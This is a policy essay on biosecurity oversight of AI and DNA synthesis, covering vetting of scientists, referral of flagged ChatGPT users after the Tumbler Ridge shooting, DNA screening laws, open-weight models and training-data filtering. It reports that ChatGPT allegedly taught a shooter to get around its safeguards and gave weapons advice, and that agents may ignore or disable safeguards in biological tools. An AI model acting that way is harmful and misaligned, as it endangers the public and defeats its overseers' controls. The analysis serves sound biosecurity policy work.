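Vetting works less well against professionals. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply and two of them intend harm. If the checks reject one of those two and a tenth of the honest applicants, about 1,000 honest scientists are denied the better tools, and about 9,000 get them, along with one scientist who intends harm.

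In this invented example, even an impressive check that catches half of all dangerous applicants only lowers their share from one in 5,000 to about one in 9,000. Any dangerous applicant who is approved can then ask questions that the public classifier would have blocked. This is a good reason to keep monitoring people after approving them, as GovAI also recommends.

The 2001 anthrax letters probably came from someone who would have passed any identity check. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, sent them. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court has tested that conclusion.

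Under its terms, OpenAI asks customers to guard against insiders with regular access reviews, separation of duties and, where appropriate, background checks. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of their credentials, which gives them a financial reason to watch for misuse. But the 24-hour rule only helps once somebody suspects something, and a scientist who asks about the pathogen they were hired to study may never make a colleague suspicious.

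An institution's confirmation is even less useful if the institution itself is misusing biology. A state laboratory could truthfully confirm that a scientist works there, that managers approved the project and that it fits the laboratory's mission, as Biopreparat's managers could have done.

Companies could exclude users from certain countries, but they have trouble verifying users' nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks.

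A slower application process gives a company more time to check applicants, and a government partner may have intelligence that the company lacks. The government may also want a say in which foreign scientists get the best tools, for reasons that have little to do with biosecurity.

### Who gets left out

Large institutions can most easily meet the requirements that make vetting credible. A pharmaceutical company already has a security department, while a laboratory with three staff cannot really separate their duties, and an independent researcher has no employer to vouch for them. A virologist in a poor country may work closest to an outbreak and have the best reason to ask about a dangerous virus, but could not have joined the GPT-Rosalind preview.

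The companies accept at least part of this criticism. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers and describes its approach as conservative. Anthropic says it is committed to making Fable usable for professional biology through trusted access.

Both companies have also offered help to smaller groups. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* gives the example of a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic disorders, and says projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. OpenAI pays for selected developers' access to GPT-Rosalind for work on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should "meaningfully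 advantage" those defending against biological threats.

So far these offers lower costs more than they widen eligibility. Anthropic's main science programme, for example, gives academics and nonprofits free credits, but the company says the programme doesn't include access to non-public models or an exemption from the usage policy.

A company can vet people who have no employer, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* invites independent security researchers to apply as individuals and aims to answer within seven business days, though individuals can get only the tier meant for defensive work. Biology could have a similar tier for people with a public record of research. A university network or an international health body could vouch for scientists in poorer countries. Someone would have to vet those organizations too, but the extra work seems worthwhile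 to include people who work where outbreaks start.

### From an alert to a referral

If a monitor flags a vetted user, the company knows the person's name and employer and can call whoever oversees the programme there. With a public account, it may have little more than an email address and a payment card. In either case, a human reviewer usually has to decide whether the alert is real.

The simplest response is to ban the account. A company can do this quickly and without anyone else's permission, but the user often comes back. The operator behind the chikungunya grant application returned to Anthropic's service within days of being banned. A banned user can also switch to another company's AI. Anthropic told other AI companies what it had found in the chikungunya case, which makes switching harder.

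If companies routinely shared the names of banned users, one mistaken ban could shut an innocent scientist out of every leading model. Sharing descriptions of suspicious behaviour instead would be fairer to the scientist but would make it harder to recognise the same person elsewhere.

A company that wants something done about the person, not just the account, has to go to the authorities. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but it doesn't generally require them to report a user who seems to be planning violence or making a weapon. The law allows a service to hand over conversations voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

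The decision is therefore largely up to the company. OpenAI's terms for biology customers require them to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within a day, but set no deadline for OpenAI to tell anyone else.

### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting did not involve biology, but it is a useful test of this last step because OpenAI's monitoring had found the shooter before the attack. OpenAI says it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, over messages about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it because the messages did not seem to show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was OpenAI's test for a referral. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had discovered a second account.

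British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). More allegations have followed. An American journalist who published some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given advice about weapons and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If any of those conversations took place after June 2025, the ban did not stop OpenAI's own model from helping the shooter.

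Many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and a visit from armed officers can also do harm, so whether OpenAI should have called the police was harder to judge at the time than it is in hindsight.

But OpenAI staff had already examined the account and thought it bad enough to ban, so most of the screening was done. A referral also doesn't have to lead to a raid, because the police can start by checking the name against records that an AI company cannot see, such as firearms licences or previous calls to the same address. Referring more of the accounts banned for planning violence therefore seems reasonable, even if most of the people involved turn out to be harmless.

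A test of imminence would work even worse in biology. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need weeks or months of help. The attacker would spend most of that time reading, planning and making mistakes, so no single week would look like an emergency. By the time the danger was imminent, the person might have stopped asking questions. A sensible rule for biology would give more weight to how serious the harm could be and how strong the evidence of intent is than to how soon the attack might come.

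The company would also need to send the referral to someone who could understand it. A local police officer can assess a threat to shoot people at a school but probably not a plan for growing bacteria. Even specialists may close a case too early, as the FBI's first Reedley investigation suggests.

OpenAI has since said that it made its referral test more flexible and set up a direct line to Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly. Tech Times UK reported that British Columbia's lawsuit alleges the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised.

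The governments have so far mostly raised questions and made requests, and have changed little. The federal government said the published conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, but at the end of October the company was challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), from The Canadian Press. Until that dispute ends, the public will have to rely heavily on OpenAI's own explanation of why it stayed silent.

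A legal duty to report would remove some of this discretion, but its effect would depend heavily on what triggered it. If companies had to report every alert, the police would get thousands of useless reports and might miss the few that mattered. A duty that began only after a human reviewer had found signs of a plan to kill people would produce far fewer reports. Companies might then review fewer alerts to avoid having to report them, so the law would also have to require review.

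## Screening of DNA orders and the attempt to make it law

The US government has done more to supervise DNA manufacturers than to supervise AI companies. Many manufacturers already check voluntarily whether an order could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which a federal agency will test those checks and federal authorities such as the FBI will receive reports of flagged orders. A Senate bill would extend screening to almost every supplier that sells to Americans.

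When an attempt depends on synthetic DNA, screening may be the best chance to stop it before any laboratory work begins. Screening is of little use against an attempt that uses only ordinary materials.

### From a sequence to a decision

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA. Software compares the string with a database of sequences of concern. It looks for close matches as well as exact ones, because natural genes vary slightly between strains.

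The harder step is deciding which matches matter. Related organisms have many similar genes, so one order can match database entries from both dangerous and harmless organisms. US guidance in 2010 proposed an automatic rule based on the closest match. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person assess the whole list of matches. Human review costs more than an automatic rule and is less consistent, since two biologists may disagree, but a biologist can see why a particular match matters.

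If the match looks serious, staff check who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the sequence fits its work. The buyer may later give the DNA to someone else, so US guidance from 2023 also covers what happens after the sale. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, explains that suppliers and customers should verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfers.

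An AI company's classifier has seconds to decide whether to stop an answer, but a DNA supplier usually takes days to make and ship an order, so its staff can telephone the customer first. On all three of Bostrom's questions, a DNA order is easier to monitor than a conversation. It usually comes before the most dangerous work, the supplier sees exactly which sequence the customer wants, and most legal orders look nothing like a sequence of concern.

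### Why a match does not prove danger

All bacteria need genes for basic jobs such as copying their DNA, and a species that causes deadly disease may share them with harmless relatives. An order can therefore match the dangerous species even if the gene has nothing to do with disease. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US rules let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk of disease or poisoning.

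Other flagged orders do involve the harmful part of an organism but have a good purpose. The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines cannot cause an infection, but they carry the instructions for one of the virus's proteins, so their developers needed part of its genetic sequence. Companies that sell diagnostic tests need pieces of a pathogen's genome to check that the tests work. A supplier that refused every match would obstruct many of the people who protect the public from disease.

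The customer's identity is often the best way to settle such cases. A request for part of a toxin gene is much easier to explain if it comes from a group that develops antidotes than if it comes from someone with no laboratory. Yet Edward You recalled that the officials who wrote the first US guidance focused much more on what people were ordering than on why.

### What screening can catch, and what it cannot

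Screening works best against someone without a scientific job who orders a recognisable sequence of concern from a company that screens. The software should detect the sequence, and the person would struggle to give a convincing reason for wanting it. Screening may also deter some people from ordering at all, but there is no way to count how many.

Screening cannot detect an attempt that involves no synthetic DNA, such as the Cologne plot, which used ordinary materials. Better software and stricter laws would not change this, because the person would never contact a DNA supplier. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the new US policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other ways to create a dangerous pathogen, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. She calls screening necessary but only one tool among many,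 and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help however an outbreak began.

Screening also cannot detect hazards that nobody has recognised, because a database can contain only known ones. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes efforts to expand these databases as at an early stage and warns that slow, uneven data collection could cause them to fall behind.

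In October 2025, a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins had exposed a weakness in screening software, and that a software update fixed most of it. After the update, the software detected about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is a good result, but all the designs were variations on proteins that experts already considered dangerous, so it is not evidence that the software could detect an entirely new hazard. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), found that updated tools performed well but concluded that new approaches were still urgently needed.

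Some suppliers may not screen at all. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a world map of more than 700 known suppliers. Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. The share that screen is probably higher, since a company can screen without advertising it. Even so, the market is far from the handful of closely monitored suppliers that Bostrom suggested.

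Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser, without ordering it from a supplier. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine and build screening into it, but it has less control afterwards than a company that ships each order. Joshua and colleagues say that securing these machines is necessary and that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

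Finally, an approved customer can misuse what they buy, just as a vetted biologist can misuse an AI model. Screening records could help investigators after an attack, and knowing that records exist may discourage some insiders.

### Refusing an order or reporting it

A refusal does little if the person can try another company. Sentinel Bio, where Joshua and colleagues work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If 80% screen, nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous order, and someone picks a supplier at random, the chance of a refusal is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If a refusal has no other consequence and the person tries a second supplier, the chance that both refuse is 0.72², or about 52%.

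If the first refusal is reported and the police act on it, the person may never get a second try. Reporting could add more protection than a modest improvement in the screening software, especially while many suppliers do not screen. Joshua and colleagues also want to develop ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement, which they see as increasingly important alongside refusals and access controls.

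The calculation is only a rough guide because Sentinel Bio's target is measured in companies rather than orders, and one large manufacturer may fill more orders than hundreds of small ones. Police would also have to pick out the few reports that mattered from those about harmless scientists. But they would start with the customer's name and an exact sequence, which is more than an AI company can give them when it has only an anonymous account.

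### Looking at what a sequence does

Most current software checks whether an order resembles something on a list. A newer approach predicts what the sequence would do. A model might estimate the shape and activity of the protein a gene encodes, and flag the gene if the protein seems likely to act like a known toxin, even if the sequence looks unfamiliar.

Screening by predicted function could close some of the gap that AI-designed proteins have opened. But someone still has to decide which functions are dangerous, so the system would miss harmful effects that nobody has thought of. Predictions can also be wrong, and a protein's effect may depend on where it ends up in the body and how much of it gets there. If the software flagged everything that might affect human cells, it would flag much ordinary drug research. For now, prediction seems more useful as an extra check on unfamiliar sequences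 than as a replacement for the lists.

Two companies may both say that they screen DNA orders, yet use different databases and disagree about which matches need an expert's review. A common test can show whether a company's system works without forcing every company to buy the same software. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends building on tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement standards, and aligning US rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization.

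Screening standards will need frequent revision, and EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), from a consortium of biological engineers, calls for regular updates. Joshua and colleagues, whose organisation has championed screening, say that technical advances in the six months before November 2026, including in AI, have already forced them to change their strategy. They remain optimistic about new screening methods, but accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped and that they might then have to give it lower priority.

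### From voluntary checks to a federal policy

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that gene synthesis was dual use. Private companies began to develop screening software soon afterwards, and suppliers used it voluntarily. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued what the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* calls the first comprehensive federal guidance. HHS (2023) set out broader but still voluntary recommendations for suppliers, makers of benchtop machines and customers.

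In April 2024 the Biden administration tied screening to research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. The government was using its purchasing power, since it funds so much research that many suppliers would want to qualify.

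But suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this left gaps, and proposed audits and tests. It also wanted Congress to put the rules into law to avoid the risk of "policy whiplash between administrations".

The rules had just begun to change. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, telling officials to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027.

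Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the official list of sequences of concern and test both software and suppliers with simulated attacks. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

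A scientist or institution that breaks the rules could immediately lose federal funding and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to supervise purchases but may also make them so cautious that they delay harmless ones. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the policy but expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

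Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but he is concerned about funding. NIST has to write standards, test software and test suppliers quickly, yet its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". A shortage could weaken the tests. It could also delay the verification of software, and officials would then have to choose between postponing the rules and leaving scientists with too few approved suppliers.

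CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the policy also requires HHS to publish a list of approved suppliers. Buyers need the list to comply, but it partly conflicts with Sentinel Bio's wish to keep bad actors uncertain about which companies might let an order through. However, a company's absence from the list will not reveal much, because a company with no federally funded customers might screen carefully and never apply.

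Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. This is a large gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to screen every customer, and those that serve both federally funded and private customers may well do so. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy also leaves older benchtop machines in use. Gronvall notes that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the machines back.

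### A bill to cover private buyers

Only Congress can close most of that gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would apply to any company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026.

The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy and screen orders for listed sequences of concern, with priority for those that could help create a pandemic pathogen. The department would have a fast procedure for adding newly discovered hazards to the list. Auditors would check the suppliers' work, and testers would place trial orders at random intervals. A company that failed would have a grace period to correct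 the problem before losing its certification.

The attorney general could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. Those sums would hurt a small supplier more than a large one. Losing certification might be a greater threat to many companies, because the bill would bar recipients of federal funds from buying their products.

Several provisions are meant to limit the burden on honest customers. Suppliers could offer faster checks to universities and other institutions with good records, and could skip customer checks for products that are clearly harmless. The government would give technical help with ambiguous results, which would be valuable to a small company without a virologist. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) also highlights a "governance sandbox" at NIST, where people could test biosecurity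 tools and new forms of oversight.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | All buyers in the United States |
| How officials check suppliers | Suppliers mostly vouch for themselves | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | Audits and random tests |
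| Suspicious orders | The framework asks suppliers to report them | Federal authorities receive reports of flagged orders | Suppliers must be able to submit information to a shared system |
| Main penalty | Compliance is a condition of funding | Up to five years without federal funding | Damages of up to $750,000 and loss of certification |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Not yet law |

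The bill covers more buyers than the new policy, but it is less specific about what happens after an alert. It sets no period for keeping records and does not explicitly require suppliers to tell the police about a suspicious order. The shared system would let someone detect patterns across companies, but suppliers would only have to be able to submit information, not actually submit it. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that submission should be mandatory. That change seems worth making, because much of the protection depends on what happens after a supplier refuses an order.

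The post also objects that the bill assumes dangerous sequences will look like known pathogens. This is only partly fair, because the bill tells NIST to study and prototype models that predict function from sequence, though these would supplement a list, not replace it. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy. It gives NIST a lot of work but authorises no money for it.

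A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. The sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

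Some members of Congress prefer a lighter approach. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes a bill to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed the bill for the floor in the week of 20 July. The bill's support for research on more accurate screening would be useful whether or not screening is mandatory, but voluntary standards mostly help companies that already want to screen.

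### Europe and Britain

The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening a legal duty for companies that supply synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the EU. The duty would apply regardless of who paid for the customer's research, which makes the proposal closer to S. 3741 than to the White House policy. The Act would also set the same basic rules for suppliers across the EU, which matters because DNA is easy to post from one member state to another.

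The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and asks customers to choose suppliers that do. A government can issue and revise guidance much faster than a law, and careful companies may follow it. But officials have little power over companies that ignore it, and the careful companies still have to compete with them on price.

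The three approaches are similar enough that a supplier could probably use one screening system for all of them, but differences between their lists would be harder to handle. If one government considered a sequence dangerous and another did not, an international supplier would have to apply the stricter list everywhere or treat customers differently by country. Hopkins includes New Zealand among the places developing rules, so the number of lists may grow.

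### Who pays, and who gets to see the orders

Suppliers pay for software, expert reviewers and customer checks. These costs are partly fixed, so small companies pay more per order. A specialist employed for $150,000 a year to review flagged orders would cost $1.50 an order at a company with 100,000 orders a year, and $150 an order at one with 1,000. Small companies could share the cost by hiring an outside screening firm, and Hopkins wants the United States to expand that industry. They can also use free software. Tessa Alexanian, one of Joshua's colleagues at Sentinel Bio, spent several years building an open-source screening tool and promoting it around the world.

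A company that pays for screening is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, which helps explain why many suppliers want a law. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, wrote an opinion piece titled *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories.

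The manufacturers' support is good evidence that they can afford to screen, but weaker evidence that everyone can, since a company that already screens would benefit from a law that raised its rivals' costs. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with gene synthesis companies, argues that uniform standards would help prevent this. That seems right if the standards measure results, but standards that required a particular company's software or a large compliance department could protect the biggest suppliers from competition.

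The AI executives also have an interest, because DNA screening is a safeguard that other companies run and pay for. Their argument is still good, because their own classifiers cannot monitor what people do with an open-weight model or a textbook, while a DNA supplier can check an order regardless of where the customer got the idea.

Confidentiality is a bigger worry for customers than for suppliers. A company's DNA orders can reveal what drug it is developing long before it applies for a patent. Suppliers already see the sequences, but a system that compares orders across companies, or sends flagged ones to the government, could expose them to more people. The U.S. Senate bill would require the shared system to preserve privacy and would exempt customer information in the system from freedom of information requests. That would protect trade secrets from competitors and journalists, but it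 would not limit what the government could do with the information.

The encrypted checks that Nielsen mentions would protect the privacy of the great majority of customers, whose orders match nothing. When an order matches, an expert usually needs to see the sequence and may need to know who ordered it. The loss of privacy therefore depends heavily on how many false positives the software produces.

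### Orders that move abroad

Customers who dislike the checks could buy from another country. S. 3741 partly addresses this by covering foreign companies that sell to people in the United States, so an American supplier could not escape the rules just by moving its factory overseas. AEI cites an estimate that North America makes up about 55% of the DNA synthesis market. Hopkins thinks access to American customers could lead many foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty.

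A foreign supplier that ignored the rules would be harder to punish. A US court can award damages against a company with no American office or property, but the money would be hard to collect. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes using the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, to stop Americans from dealing with foreign suppliers that do not meet US standards. This would give those suppliers a strong commercial reason to screen, but it could also cut American scientists off from useful products. A government in a trade dispute might also blacklist companies for reasons unrelated to biosecurity.

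None of this applies to a customer outside the United States who buys from a supplier with no American customers. NTI wants Congress to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers as well. This would protect more people, but some of those customers might switch to local companies that do not screen. Switching is probably unlikely for a university that cares about quality and delivery times, and more likely for the rare buyer who wants to avoid questions.

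Zakaria and colleagues think many suppliers in poorer countries operate without screening rules because their governments have not yet considered the issue, not because anyone opposes it. They recommend that companies adopt screening in steps, and want governments to lower the cost of starting. A small supplier might begin with free software and add expert review later. Partial screening would miss more than a full system, but it would be a considerable improvement for a supplier that currently checks nothing, and would cost much less than a trade dispute.

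## Models that can be downloaded and run without oversight

A DNA supplier can check an order even if the customer planned it with an AI model that nobody monitors. Open-weight models make unmonitored planning easy, and by December 2026 the best ones were about three months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. If someone used a downloaded model to plan an attempt with ordinary materials, neither a DNA supplier nor an AI company would see it.

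### What the developer can no longer do

A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer cannot read or block its answers and has no account to ban. If the scientists in Anthropic's five cases had used a downloaded model, the company's investigators would have had no messages to examine.

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, and the downloaded model keeps that training. But even the best open-weight model on SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and users can alter a model they download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by the harm it could do after deliberate tampering.

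The developer also cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. According to SecureBio, Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, when the US government reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. If people had already downloaded Fable 5, Anthropic could only have stopped distributing new copies.

### A lag of about three months

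Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the general test scores of the leading open-weight models. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5 had reached the score of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days earlier.

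These numbers depend on the date. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers of open models may be preparing their models for the public benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

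The comparison with Fable 5.1 is worrying because Anthropic relies on classifiers to stop that model from helping people make known weapons. If ability in biology rose in step with general ability, a model about as helpful as Fable 5.1, but without the classifiers, would have been free to download since early November.

There are good reasons to doubt that skill at coding and skill at scientific computing rise together. In the test results Amazon (2026) published when it released Ergo, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on one coding test, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Kimi scored 35.7%, while three leading closed models scored between 61% and 70%. But closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored less than 10% on the same tasks, so a large gap in scores may represent only a few months of progress.

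Computer security shows a similar pattern. Kimi K3, an earlier version, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out. British and American government institutes then tested its hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models. The British institute, AISI, had also tested two other Chinese open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

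SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a new flagship model, scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions but lower on molecular biology.

The public results on open-weight models and biology are harder to interpret than those on hacking. BioTIER counts refusals, which provide little evidence about ability, and Reflection's planning trial with Kimi K3 was inconclusive. A government test of the models' ability in biology, like the one for hacking, would be much more useful than another general ranking.

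The largest open models are hard to run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up roughly 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Many people therefore use such models through a hosting company, which could run classifiers much as Anthropic does. But the model's developer has little say in whether the host runs them, and a customer who rents computers to run a private copy is much less visible. Smaller models run on ordinary laptops, and they keep improving.

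### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model after release, so it may try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material, usually by filtering the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the data used to train language models. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge that could help with a biological weapon. This protection withstood up to 300 million tokens (more than 200 million words) of later training intended to undo it. Refusal training alone would be expected to hold up much less well, because it leaves more hidden knowledge in the model for someone to recover.

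The questions were only a stand-in for real misuse, so a low score does not prove that a model would be useless to an attacker. Filtering affects only what a model learns in training, and many models can now search the internet, where they could find what was filtered out. Filters, like classifiers, cover only known dangers.

Specialised biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text, and the same method has a clear drawback for them. The best-known example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, developed with the chip company NVIDIA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, taken from more than 128,000 genomes. It learned to predict the next nucleotide, much as a language model predicts the next word. In tests on BRCA1,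 a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. The developers released its weights, code and training data.

The developers of Evo 2, a biological AI model, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, reports that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. The developers intended this, but it also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to design vaccines.

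Arc Institute also said that the developers had ensured Evo 2 would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. The developers could promise this only for the version they released. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by other researchers showing that later training can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. According to the paper, nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the exclusion, so it is hard to say how much of the protection is left. The paper treats the durability of filtering in biological models as an open question, and the encouraging results from language models may not carry over to them.

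The same study describes a newer technique that might preserve more of a model's usefulness to scientists. During training, developers concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which they can then remove. They could release the reduced model for anyone to download and give vetted scientists, such as virologists, access to the complete one. But they would have to guard the complete model, because a single leak would make it an open-weight model too.

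### AI agents that operate biological tools

Specialised tools like Evo 2 used to be somewhat protected from misuse because they were hard to use. A user had to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. In its July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents can increasingly do these jobs for people who could not do them alone. It cites a RAND study in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

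The brief describes two dangers. Agents could lower the barriers for people without training by explaining tools, fixing errors and linking several steps together. An agent can do this by making existing tools easier to use, without making any scientific discovery. Agents could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts design something that would otherwise have been impractical.

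Evidence of misuse in a chat is in the questions and answers, but an agent may leave it spread across the code it runs, the data it opens and the tools it uses, with no single step that looks alarming. The Forum therefore wants separate monitoring for agents, with extra authorisation and human review for the riskiest work. It doubts that safeguards inside each biological tool would be enough, because experiments suggest that agents may ignore or disable them.

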